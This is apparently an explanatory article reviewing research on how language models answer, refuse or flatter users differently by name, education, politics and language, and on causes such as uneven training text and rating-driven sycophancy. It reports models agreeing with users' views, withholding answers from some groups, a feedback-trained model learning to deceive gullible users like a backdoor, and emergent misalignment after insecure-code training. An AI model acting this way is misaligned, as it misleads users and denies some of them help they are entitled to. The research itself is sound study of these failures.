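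The effect was small. The gender score was below 0.1% for random chats, and every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed below 1% on every task. Scores for race were mostly even lower, but the judge's ratings of Hispanic and White pairs correlated only weakly with people's ratings (0.34, compared with 0.86 for gender). Users with Asian-sounding names sometimes got recommendations for Asian restaurants. Some people would resent this presumption, but the restaurants may be good. In an example the researchers invented, a model tells John to become a doctor and Mary to become a nurse. This would be worse, because following the advice could affect Mary's whole career.

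Eloundou and colleagues also checked whether answer quality differed by gender or race. They had GPT-4o score GPT-4o mini's answers on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and clarity, and found no significant differences. This is good evidence that names didn't make ordinary answers much worse, but GPT-4o had no answer key and could have missed errors.

The names represented two genders and four ethnic groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and White. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* acknowledges that the study mainly covers English conversations and common American names. It did not test nationality, religion, education or fluency in English, so it does not show how ChatGPT treats users like Alexei.

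### Why OpenAI's result looks milder

A first name is a much weaker cue than a biography. "Ashley" suggests a gender and perhaps an ethnicity, but Alexei's biography states that he had little schooling, repeats the point in dialect and adds his village and hobbies. In OpenAI's study, the rate of stereotyping also depended on how ChatGPT received the name, and was about twice as high when the name came from memory as when it came from custom instructions.

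In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six such cues to a user's age, gender or ethnicity across seven models: a name or an explicit statement, each in either the system prompt or the user's message, and earlier conversations, either real or synthetic. Some of the questions came from Kearney and colleagues. Highly explicit cues produced stronger bias than subtle ones. Weeber and colleagues also cite Tonneau and colleagues, who found the strongest effects for dialect and explicit statements, both of which appear in Alexei's biography.

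The choice of cue can even change which group seems to be favoured, so audits that each use a single cue can reach different conclusions. In one of the study's examples, Google's Gemma 3 answered yes to a health question when it had no information about the user. When the user gave a name, it answered yes only to the man. When the system prompt stated the user's gender, it answered yes only to the non-binary user. When the cue came from earlier conversations, it answered yes to everyone.

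The tasks differ as well. TruthfulQA consists of questions that models tend to get wrong, while they are less likely to make mistakes on most ordinary requests. An average over random chats could therefore hide a loss that matters a great deal to a student. For example, if exam-like questions make up 2% of chats and a model's accuracy on them falls by 25 points for some group, its accuracy over all chats falls by only half a point.

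The measures also make different findings more likely. The MIT researchers counted right and wrong answers, so their measure included every error. OpenAI's main measure counted stereotypes, so it would score zero if a model gave women more wrong answers than men but stereotyped neither. Only the separate comparison of quality could have detected that difference in accuracy.

Most of the alarming figures in the MIT study are for Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 was within about a point of its SciQ baseline for all four users in the matched pairs, and two to three points below it for the other less educated users. The two studies therefore mostly agree about OpenAI's models of that period. Nobody has published a test of names on Claude 3 Opus, so the studies can't be compared on that model.

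### Which facts a user gets

Two users can both get true answers and still learn different things. *ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as housing costs and abortion access. It repeated each request for 100 personas modelled on the American population, with details such as age, sex, education and occupation. The models, run in November 2025, included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.

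To compare two answers, the researchers turned each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, u and v, and computed their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

A score of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction, so the answers have roughly the same meaning. The average score was 0.86, and models ranged from 0.91 for Grok 4 to 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Answers about the trade deficit were the most alike, and those about housing costs were the least alike. This difference probably has more to do with the available statistics than with politics, because the government publishes standard monthly trade figures, while housing costs vary by region and there are many ways to measure them.

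To control for random variation, Banyas and colleagues asked each model one question, about the health effects of genetically modified food, 100 times with the same persona. For 20 of the 25 models, answers to different personas were less alike than these repeated answers, which would be very unlikely if the persona made no difference. When they compared only the organisations and other entities named in the answers, 14 of the 25 models showed the same pattern, about as many as expected by chance. So the persona seems to have changed the emphasis of the answers more than the institutions they cited. However, a control with one topic and one persona is weak support for a claim about 15 topics.

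Some of the differences seem helpful to users. Asked whether the US-Mexico border is secure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave users under 21 a simpler answer, which compared showing border documents to showing a library card. Qwen3-Max began some answers to the same question with law enforcement and others with geography. The users who got law enforcement first had an average age of 39, and those who got geography first had an average age of 21. Banyas and colleagues suspect that the model associates age and sex with views on border control. But a group with an average age of 21 probably includes many children, and geography may be an easier place to start.

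The answers about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict are harder to dismiss. One answer from a Qwen3 model stated that Arab leaders had rejected the United Nations' partition plan, while another described two national movements that both sought self-determination in the same territory. Both statements are true, but a reader who saw only the first would be more likely to blame the Arab side. If a model regularly gave one or the other according to the user's background, users would come away with different ideas of who was responsible. Banyas and colleagues don't report which personas got which answer, so the difference between these two could be random variation.

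The similarity score doesn't measure truth, so a model that gave everyone the same five falsehoods would score very well. All the personas were American and all the questions were in English, so the study doesn't show whether an Israeli and a Palestinian who asked about the conflict would get the same five facts.

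## Refusals and political answers that depend on the user's politics

A model can treat users differently according to their politics by refusing one side more often, or by giving the two sides different answers. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) studied refusals by GPT-3.5, which ran the free version of ChatGPT at the time and has since been replaced.

### Refusals by GPT-3.5

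Each test conversation began with a short autobiography written by GPT-3.5, followed by a request. The political requests were for an argument or a policy, such as a way to dismantle public healthcare. GPT-4o labelled the replies and counted a change of subject as a refusal. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 refused.

| Request | Conservative personas | Liberal personas |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 44% | 76% |
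| Liberal | 68% | 40% |

GPT-3.5 mostly withheld arguments that the user was likely to disagree with, and it did so almost equally for conservatives and liberals. When users asked only for their own side's arguments, it refused conservatives 44% of the time and liberals 40%. If they had asked equally often for both sides' arguments, the rates would have been 56% and 58%. For example, a conservative student preparing to argue the liberal side of a debate would have had more trouble getting help than a liberal classmate preparing for the same side.

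These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues kept only requests that GPT-3.5 had refused for some trial personas and answered for others. When personas asked for dangerous or illegal information instead, their stated politics made no significant difference.

The researchers also measured whether GPT-3.5 treated people as conservative when they hadn't mentioned politics. For each persona q, they listed the refusal rate for every request, r(q). They compared this list with the average lists for openly conservative and openly liberal personas, r(C) and r(L). A group's "guardrail conservatism" is the average, over its personas, of

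ρ(r(q), r(C)) − ρ(r(q), r(L))

where ρ is the correlation between two lists. The score is high if GPT-3.5 refuses the group the same things that it refuses conservatives. If a persona's list had a correlation of 0.7 with the conservatives' list and 0.5 with the liberals', its score would be 0.2.

The scores followed American voting patterns. Older personas scored as more conservative than younger ones, men as more conservative than women, and White personas as more conservative than Black ones. Scores also varied with a persona's favourite NFL (American football) team, with a correlation of 0.42 between the score for each team and how Republican its real fans are. That correlation accounts for only about 18% of the variation between teams.

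The title refers to the Los Angeles Chargers, whose fans GPT-3.5 refused most often on every kind of request, both liberal and conservative. An inference about politics can't explain that, but the wording of the Chargers fans' autobiographies might, since there were only a few per team and some team had to have the highest refusal rate. In a separate check, two sets of personas for the same ethnic group sometimes had significantly different refusal rates.

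*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports a similar effect of race in a newer test. It isolated 706 prompts that a model completed for some stated identities and refused for others. On these prompts, refusal rates for users described as Black and users described as White differed by more than 11 standard errors. Picking prompts with mixed results guarantees some variation in refusals, but chance alone would not make that variation follow race.

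### Whether a system answers, and what it says

Timoneda's preregistered experiment tested much newer systems: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, xAI's Grok 4.3, Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Its 7,500 conversations covered two topics people disagree about (abortion and Catalan independence), two with settled answers (climate change and the evil of Nazism), and pineapple on pizza as the control.

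On abortion, Catalonia and climate change, the simulated user held one of five randomly assigned positions, from strongly on one side through undecided to strongly on the other. The strongly conservative user, for instance, called abortion murder and wanted to ban it without exceptions. On Nazism, the user either thought history judged the Nazis too harshly or was neutral. In other conversations, the user revealed nothing before asking the question. Each combination of system, topic and user had 50 conversations.

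Timoneda separates two parts of an answer. Engagement is whether the system takes a position of its own, and stance is what that position is. Two judge models scored stance from 0 to 10. On abortion, 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases. The system's policy, which he calls its speech regime, is

π(e, s, τ | u, t)

The policy π describes how engagement e and stance s depend on the user's politics u and the topic t. The symbol τ stands for what the system conveys without stating a position, for example through the wording of a refusal. A system that ignores its users' politics has the same π for every u. The table shows five types of policy.

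| Type | Whom it answers | Does its position follow the user? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engager | Most users | Yes | GPT-5.5 on abortion |
| Fixed position | Most users | No | Claude on climate change |
| Abstainer | Almost nobody | No | Gemma on abortion |
| Selective abstainer | Some groups more than others | Yes or no | Claude on abortion |
| Conditional engager | Few users | Yes | DeepSeek on abortion |

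He reached the closed models through their developers' programming interfaces. The results may therefore leave out instructions that ChatGPT and other consumer apps add.

### Abortion and Catalan independence

The next table compares the two most extreme users on abortion. The percentages are the share of answers in which the system took a position, and the last two columns give the average position when it did.

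| System | Answered strong liberals | Answered strong conservatives | Position for liberals | Position for conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 76% | 8.40 | 4.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 35% | moderate | moderate |
| Grok 4.3 | 24% | 14% | 4.05 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26% | 16% | 8.21 | 0.09 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31% | 9% | 8.35 | 6.65 |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | none | none |

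DeepSeek told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and told strong conservatives that it should be illegal in all cases. Few users got either answer, so the difference could come from an unusual subset of conversations. To check, Timoneda discarded the surplus answers from whichever side a system had answered more often, first those at the top of the scale and then those at the bottom. The remaining gap was at least 7.8 points for DeepSeek, 3.3 for Grok and 1.2 for Mistral, but Claude's could have been zero.

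He concludes that GPT-5.5 treats the two sides asymmetrically, because it gives liberals a strongly liberal position and conservatives only a compromise. But its position was already 6.79 when it knew nothing about the user, and it moved about 1.6 points from there towards strong liberals and 2 points towards strong conservatives. This comparison is rough, because the 6.79 covers only first answers, while the other averages include answers given under pressure. Still, the asymmetry seems to come more from GPT-5.5's slanted starting position than from how far it moves for each side.

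Claude is the clearest case of a system whose willingness to take a position depended on the user's politics. It took a position in about a third of its answers to strong conservatives and in only 3% of its answers to everyone else. Its positions with strong conservatives were sometimes liberal and sometimes conservative, so it wasn't simply agreeing with them. Its replies earlier in the conversations, before the question, also differed. When the strong conservative summed up by calling for an abortion ban with no exceptions, every reply argued for exceptions such as ectopic pregnancy, which can kill the mother. When the strong liberal said that abortion should be legal, "full stop", Claude took a side in only 10% of its replies. Claude may have taken positions more often with strong conservatives because it treated a total ban as a danger to someone's life, though the experiment can't confirm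 that.

The conversations with DeepSeek and Mistral were also more revealing than their direct answers. Both models refused to answer about three quarters of the direct questions on abortion, but they had already agreed with much of what the user said. DeepSeek's last replies before the direct question had an average score of 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals.

Systems didn't always follow the same policy on Catalonia as on abortion. Claude refused nearly everyone who asked about Catalonia, while DeepSeek answered about two thirds of the time, and its answers moved from 1.74 for strong supporters of Spanish unity to 9.81 for strong supporters of independence. DeepSeek took a position in 19% of its first answers and in at least 95% after the user pressed it. Grok answered strong unionists 56% of the time and strong supporters of independence 5% of the time, and it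 leaned unionist with everybody.

### Questions with settled answers

Every system condemned Nazism when answering either user, however hard the user pressed. Answers on climate change were nearly as stable. For GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral, the average answers to the strongest sceptic and the strongest believer differed by less than 0.2 points on a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus.

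Grok's answers on climate change averaged 9.64 without information about the user but 6.78 for strong climate sceptics. Most of its answers to sceptics accepted that humans cause climate change but played down the danger, and roughly a quarter took the sceptic's side outright. Gemma kept to the science when it took a position, but it took one in only 52% to 58% of its answers to sceptics, compared with at least 96% of its answers to everyone else.

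A supplementary test on vaccine safety, scored by a single judge model, had similar results. Grok's answers to moderate sceptics averaged 3.71, which means substantial doubt that vaccines are safe and effective on this scale. Gemma refused 47% of the questions from strong sceptics and at most 5% of those from anyone else.

### Gun control and two versions of Grok

In the abortion conversations, the user later asked whether people should have free access to guns, a subject that hadn't come up. Only Grok's answers varied with the user's views on abortion in the way party politics would predict. When it took a position, it gave a bare "Yes" 35% of the time to strong opponents of abortion, 6% of the time to moderate opponents, and never to supporters of abortion rights.

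The 35% is 16 of 46 answers. The overall trend was also not significant when Timoneda used only one of the two judges, which had given a bare "Yes" and a bare "No" the same score. The user asked the gun question just after asking the system to guess their ideology, which made ideology more likely to carry over into the answer than in an ordinary chat. It is mildly reassuring that five systems showed no carry-over even then.

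Grok's behaviour on abortion also changed between versions. The table compares Grok 3, from February 2026, with Grok 4.3, from July. One judge scored both, so some figures for Grok 4.3 differ from those above.

| User | Grok 3 answered | Grok 3 position | Grok 4.3 answered | Grok 4.3 position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 | 29% | 4.41 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.90 | 33% | 3.58 |
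| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.00 | 16% | 0.83 |

When Grok 3 took a position, it agreed with the user, whether liberal or conservative, but it took a position with strong conservatives in only 2 of 150 answers. Grok 4.3 also agreed with strong conservatives, but it gave strong liberals a slightly restrictive position. It was fairer in one respect: the gap between how often it took a position with strong liberals and with strong conservatives was 13 points, down from about 22 for Grok 3. With refusals scored as 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72.

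The change fits the stated aims of xAI, whose leaders promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" assistants. It could also be a side effect of other training. Nobody can repeat the February test, because Grok 3 is no longer available.

### An eightfold difference between right and left

Törnberg and Schimmel found that models shifted their answers much more towards conservatives than towards liberals. On the most partisan questions, 70–77% of answers were closer to Democrats' views without a cue. A Republican cue lowered that share by 28 to 62 percentage points, to 14–43%, while a Democratic cue raised it by 10 to 17 points, to 85–93%.

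The main measure is the Wasserstein distance between a model's answers and those of each party's supporters in real surveys. It reflects how many answers would have to move along the list of options, and how far, to turn one set into the other. On this measure, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left, and it was larger in all six models.

Törnberg and Schimmel think that models assume that someone who asks survey questions is a researcher and that researchers want liberal answers, so learning that the asker is a progressive Democrat changes little. To test this, they asked the models which option the asker wanted to hear. The models chose the option that Democrats prefer 75% of the time with no cue, 87% when the asker was a progressive Democrat, and 19% when the asker was a conservative Republican.

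Part of the asymmetry is a ceiling effect. If 73% of answers are already closer to Democrats' views, the share can rise by only 27 points but can fall by 73. At the middle of each range, the Democratic cue produced a little over half of the possible rise, and the Republican cue produced about three fifths of the possible fall. By this comparison, the models accommodated the two parties about equally.

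The models that started furthest left also moved furthest right under the Republican cue, with a correlation of 0.80. Törnberg and Schimmel interpret this as accommodation, because a model with firm liberal views should have resisted the cue. But with only six models, the correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It would also arise if all the models ended up in about the same place, because those that started further left would have moved further.

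Two of their other results count against the idea that models lean left mainly to please a researcher. When the models rated the unnamed asker's politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, almost exactly the middle. When the asker claimed to be a retiree or an ordinary American, the answers to the 30 most partisan questions moved right by only about 0.03 on the distance measure, compared with 0.47 when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. If the models leaned left to please researchers, replacing the researcher with a retiree should have reduced the lean much more. The lean is probably mostly the models' own default, but it doesn't reliably predict the answers a declared conservative will get.

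### Following the label instead of the person

The users in these two experiments stated either their party or their opinion. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately and together. The researchers asked 13 models for an opinion on short news items that contained evidence for both sides. Some prompts described the user as a member of one of nine American political groups, some included a first-person argument for one side, and some did both. Three judge models scored the answers from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

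Labelling the user as a member of a group was enough to shift all 13 models' answers, each towards the views that model associated with the group. Models that shifted more in response to labels tended to shift less towards opinions the user stated (correlation −0.76). Kimi K2.5's answers differed by 15.8 points between right-leaning and left-leaning labels, but when a user with no label argued for a position, its answers moved away from that position. Llama 3.3's answers differed by 4.6 points for labels and 10.3 for stated opinions. A test that used only stated opinions would therefore have missed most of Kimi's tendency to adjust its answers to the user's politics.

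A user's political label could outweigh the view they expressed. When a user labelled a "Committed Conservative" argued for a left-leaning view, answers from Kimi and OpenAI's GPT-OSS each moved almost seven points to the right. The exact size of the shift is uncertain because the judges agreed less with one another when a prompt had both a label and an argument. A conservative who favours tighter pollution rules would still have good reason to complain about an answer written for the average conservative.

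Fu and colleagues also recorded whether an answer left out one side's facts or arguments. This happened in 9% of answers with no cue, 20% with a label and 28% with a stated opinion. Their prompt presented the label as the background of the user the model was writing for, which is close to an instruction to adapt the answer. A label stored in the model's memory might have less effect.

### Refusals that depend on the language of the question

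A user's language is a better clue to their country than to their party, but it can affect whether a model answers them at all. In the most striking case, Google's chatbot refused most questions about Putin in Russian but few in English. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compared how often different models refused questions about political figures in different languages. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian, and YandexGPT also did so in Spanish. Other models showed no clear tendency to refuse more in their developer's main language. Some of the replies counted as refusals were only statements that the model had no information about the person, which isn't censorship.

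The form of a refusal can also change with the language. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found that Chinese models were more likely to deflect in Chinese and to refuse openly in English. A user may not realise that a change of subject is a refusal, and an audit that counts only open refusals will miss it.

Liu and colleagues also found that Chinese models refused political requests about China more often than identical requests about a foreign or fictional country. The models refused requests that would help people organise more often than requests for criticism, even when the aim was a peaceful show of support for the government. The refusals therefore depend mostly on the content of the request, and they hinder a loyal citizen planning a rally as well as a dissident. They still affect people in China most, because people there are most likely to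 ask about organising in China.

Outright refusal is rare in some kinds of political writing. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages and found 790 refusals among 73,914 passages, or about 1%. Language had more effect on the passages' content. Each model wrote a case for a position, a case against it and some neutral passages, and the researchers measured where the neutral ones fell between the two cases.

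The prompt's language explained 62% of the systematic variation in that neutral point, and the choice of model explained 12%. But the systematic part was small, because 88% of all the variation came from differences between prompts on the same topic in the same language. No language leaned the same way on every topic. Someone who writes in Greek or Thai may get a different "neutral" account of democracy than someone who writes in English, but not a reliably more conservative one.

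### Is accommodation a service?

The case for accommodating users' politics is strongest on questions of value, which have no correct answer. A user who opposes abortion and wants help choosing a candidate may be best served by an answer that takes this view as given, just as a vegetarian wants recipes without meat. Giving everyone the same answer isn't neutral either. If GPT-5.5 gave all its users its default position on abortion, conservatives would get a mildly liberal answer even when the system had evidence that they disagreed. Gemma refuses everyone, which treats users equally but gives them little help.

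However, the users in Timoneda's conversations asked for a straight answer to help them form an opinion, not for their own view back. GPT-5.5 presented a position as its own view when it would have given somebody else a different one, and the users had no way of knowing this. People who ask for a second opinion and get their own repeated back become more confident without learning anything. Fu and colleagues cite research in which conversations with AI made extreme attitudes worse and raised people's confidence in biased views.

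Users who are flattered also lose whatever they would have gained from disagreement. In an experiment by Costello and colleagues, which Timoneda cites, conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%. A system that agreed with conspiracy theorists would presumably not have had that effect.

Users who are refused an answer have a different complaint, that someone else got one. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), every style of refusal left users with a worse impression than a full answer did, and a partial answer with general information did the least damage. But a refusal in Timoneda's sense can be a fair summary of both sides that doesn't choose one. A user who gets such a summary loses very little, and may be better off than one who gets the system's opinion.

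Much of this disagreement depends on what the user wanted. Accommodation is easy to defend when people have stated their values and want help acting on them, and a system could make it more honest by saying that its answer assumes those values. It is much harder to defend when the question has a correct answer, or when the system guesses someone's values from a label. Timoneda notes that neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's account of its even-handedness test specifies how a system should treat a user whose politics it has inferred.

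### Which groups are worse off

The case that users are disadvantaged is strongest for climate and vaccine sceptics. Grok gives them less accurate answers than it gives other users, and Gemma answers them less often. In the USA, climate sceptics are mostly on the right, so Grok, which its makers promoted as an alternative to "woke" assistants, misinforms conservatives more than liberals.

GPT-3.5's refusals disadvantaged people on both sides when they asked for their opponents' arguments. Fu and colleagues also recorded omitted facts, which make answers worse, but they measured this loss for labels in general and did not establish that one party's supporters lost more. Russian speakers who ask about Putin also lose information, but because of their language, whatever their politics.

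Claude answers users on one side of the abortion debate far more often than users on the other, and Grok does the same on Catalonia. Whether this disparity is a disadvantage depends on whether a chatbot's opinion on such a question is worth having. A strong liberal who gets a balanced summary from Claude isn't obviously worse off than a strong conservative who gets an argument.

The changes in GPT-5.5's answers on abortion and the shifts that Törnberg and Schimmel measured show that answers differed, but not that any group got worse ones, because most of the questions have no correct answer and nobody scored how useful the answers were. The same is true of the changes in neutral passages between languages. A clearer test of disadvantage would have declared Democrats and Republicans ask the same tax question or submit the same broken program, then check whose answers were correct.

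## How unequal treatment arises without intent

A developer can unintentionally produce a model that serves some groups worse than others. The training text may represent some groups poorly, the people who rate answers may reward the wrong thing, or training on one subject may change how the model behaves on another. Experiments support all three explanations, but they measured something other than worse answers for a particular group.

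### Uneven training text

Training on raw text adjusts a model's weights so that the text becomes more probable. Writing that resembles much of the training data becomes easy to predict, while unfamiliar writing stays hard. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text t made up of L tokens, which are words or fragments of words, it is

perplexity = 2^(−log₂ P(t) / L)

where P(t) is the probability the model gives to the whole text. The exponent is the average number of bits per token. At 3.0 bits per token the perplexity is 8, so the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose between eight equally likely tokens each time. At 3.2 bits it is 9.2.

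Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, tested five models from Google, Alibaba and Meta on party manifestos and parliamentary speeches in 37 languages. They tested each model before and after instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests. In most languages, how well the models predicted a text depended significantly on which party it came from.

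To compare parties across countries, Lerner and Yvon sorted them into five families. In each of ten languages, the family a model predicted best got four points and the one it predicted worst got none. If party made no difference, each family would average about two. Social democrats averaged 3.0 to 3.3, the highest of any family in nine of the ten models. Nationalists and the radical right averaged 0.4 to 0.8.

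Ranks don't show how large the differences are, but some are substantial. Before instruction training, Llama 3.1 70B needed an average of 117 bits to encode a text from a manifesto of Portugal's Socialist Party and 141 bits to encode a text of similar length from the far-right party Chega.

The pattern was less clear in the European Parliament. The same model's perplexity was 17.7 for social democrats, 20.6 for liberals, 21.0 for greens and 21.7 for members in no group. Yet it was only 17.9 for Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a right-wing Eurosceptic group that included the UK Independence Party, so nationalism alone evidently doesn't make a speech hard to predict.

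Poor prediction matters to a speaker if it leads to poor translation. In *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, Lerner and Yvon (2025) had five models translate 23,386 sentences from the European Parliament in all 420 directions between 21 languages. They compared the results with the Parliament's own translations, using two automatic scores. Translations of speakers from the large centre-left, centre-right and centre groups scored highest. Those of the radical left nearly always scored lowest, even when Lerner and Yvon allowed for differences in the topics parties talk about.

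These differences were consistent but small. When Llama 3.1 70B translated into English, its score for overlap with the official text was 41.6 out of 100 for social democrats and 39.8 for the radical left. The original language mattered far more, with scores of 48.7 for Spanish and 33.2 for Lithuanian.

In the later study, Lerner and Yvon found that the groups whose speeches a model predicted poorly also tended to get poor translations. When the model could see the original speech while predicting the official translation, the correlations ranged from −0.52 to −0.95. This link is almost true by definition, because a model that gives the official translation a low probability is unlikely to produce it. When the model saw only the text it was predicting, the correlations ranged from −0.26 to −0.88. With eight groups, a rank correlation has to reach about −0.74 to meet the usual significance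 threshold, and only some of the correlations for the Qwen models did.

Instruction training barely changed which groups a model predicted badly. Perplexities before and after this training had a correlation of 0.99 for the Qwen and Llama models and 0.97 for Gemma, which suggests that the differences come from the raw text. However, gaps can grow even when the correlation is this high. Gemma's perplexity was 24% higher for members without a group than for social democrats before instruction training, and 34% higher afterwards.

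### Scarce text or unusual text?

High perplexity doesn't prove that a party's texts were scarce in the training data. Some writing is hard to predict even when a model has learned from a lot of it. A poem, for example, is harder to predict than a weather forecast. A party that often uses irony, insults or obscure names could have high perplexity even if its texts were common in the training data. Lerner and Yvon couldn't check how common each party's texts were, because the models' developers don't publish their training data.

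*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined models whose training data is public. Left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones, depending on the dataset. Across eight policy issues, the average correlation between the positions in the data and those the models took was 0.88. Ceron and colleagues point out that the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

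A shortage of right-leaning text would not explain Lerner and Yvon's results well, since the models predicted conservatives fairly well and greens and the radical left badly. A shortage of text by and about small parties would explain them somewhat better. Researchers could test this cleanly by training a model on more text from a poorly predicted party and checking whether the gap closes on speeches the model has not seen.

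It is also unclear how much this harms users. Politicians and their staff wrote these texts, and high perplexity on someone's writing doesn't imply a worse answer to their question. Translation is where the harm is most direct. The Conference on the Future of Europe used machine translation so that citizens could debate across languages, and even slightly garbled translations put speakers at a disadvantage in such a debate.

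### How ratings teach agreement

Uneven text can't easily explain why models tell users what they want to hear, but ratings can. Suppose that a user states a false belief, and that a model agrees with it 20% of the time before it has learned from any ratings. Raters who compare an agreeing answer with a correction choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. The second model, which learns to predict their choices, gives each answer a score r, and usually assumes that

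P(raters prefer y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(y) − r(y′)]))

Agreeing answers have to score 0.2 higher than corrections to match the raters' 55% preference for agreement. Further training then multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here r is the answer's score, and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If β is 5, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e, from 0.25 to 0.68, and the model agrees with the false belief about 40% of the time, up from 20%.

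Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this result. They also used public reward models, which are trained to predict ratings, to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts in which the user was wrong. On 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When Shapira and colleagues generated several answers to each of these prompts and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common as the number of answers grew. On the other prompts, which were the majority, agreement became less common.

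It is uncertain whether human raters prefer agreement to truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though raters also favoured truthful answers. Researchers at Meta have since separated agreement with users who are right from agreement with users who are wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) analysed three collections of human ratings. When two answers differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in two collections and 52% in the third.

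Much of that preference was for agreeing with users who made valid points. When users made invalid moral claims, raters on the public site Chatbot Arena still favoured agreement by 23 percentage points. Raters in the third collection, who came from five countries, slightly favoured disagreement with such claims. The bias therefore seems to depend on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge.

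A judge model can introduce the same bias when it replaces human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on 20 such sets of instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions rewarded the opposite values. The researchers had picked those 20 values because they seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement. Another 20 values, picked at random, increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

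This has also gone wrong in a real product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. The company began to withdraw it after three days. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said its changes had weakened the main reward.

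### From agreement to unequal treatment

For ratings to cause a disparity between groups, the model has to learn that different users reward different answers.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on feedback from simulated users, some of whom told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Users whose background suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot gave it good ratings for encouraging them. Although nobody had instructed the model to tell users apart, it learned to encourage those users and give the others proper advice, even when only 2% of users were gullible.

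Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, although no attacker planted this one. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained models often scored no worse than before. But the users were simulated, and their backgrounds contained deliberate clues to how gullible they were. The experiment shows that feedback can teach a model this behaviour, but it doesn't measure how often feedback from real users does.

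Stored information about a user can also make a model more likely to wrongly agree with that user, even after training has finished. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on false or doubtful claims written to suit particular personas. Placing the persona's profile just before the claim raised inappropriate agreement by seven points on average, while a different persona's profile made little difference. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

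Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings also explain why the models they tested gave less educated users worse answers. Raters who know little about a subject probably prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, so a model might learn to repeat misconceptions to people who seem uneducated. For refusals, they suggest instead that training may discourage a model from answering when it might mislead someone. In one of their examples, Claude declined to answer a question because the terminology seemed too far from the user's life in a "small village".

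They tested neither idea. The first works only if the ratings connect a misconception with the way its believers write. This is plausible if the same person writes a request and rates the answers, but less so if a stranger rates them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own requests, but haven't tested that either. The first idea also doesn't obviously explain why Claude did so much worse for less educated Iranians than for less educated Americans.

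The effect of education may not be general. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) tested six models, including Claude 3 Opus, on 750 reasoning tasks preceded by a biography of a very educated or very uneducated user. Average accuracy differed by only 0.1%. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' explanation predicts the largest gap on common misconceptions, which reasoning tasks don't test, so this result doesn't refute them.

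### Training that spills over

Training a model on one matter can change its behaviour on another that the developer never considered. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite, as a mild example, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's finding that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which might also explain DeepSeek-R1's insecure code. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, and in some it asserted that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

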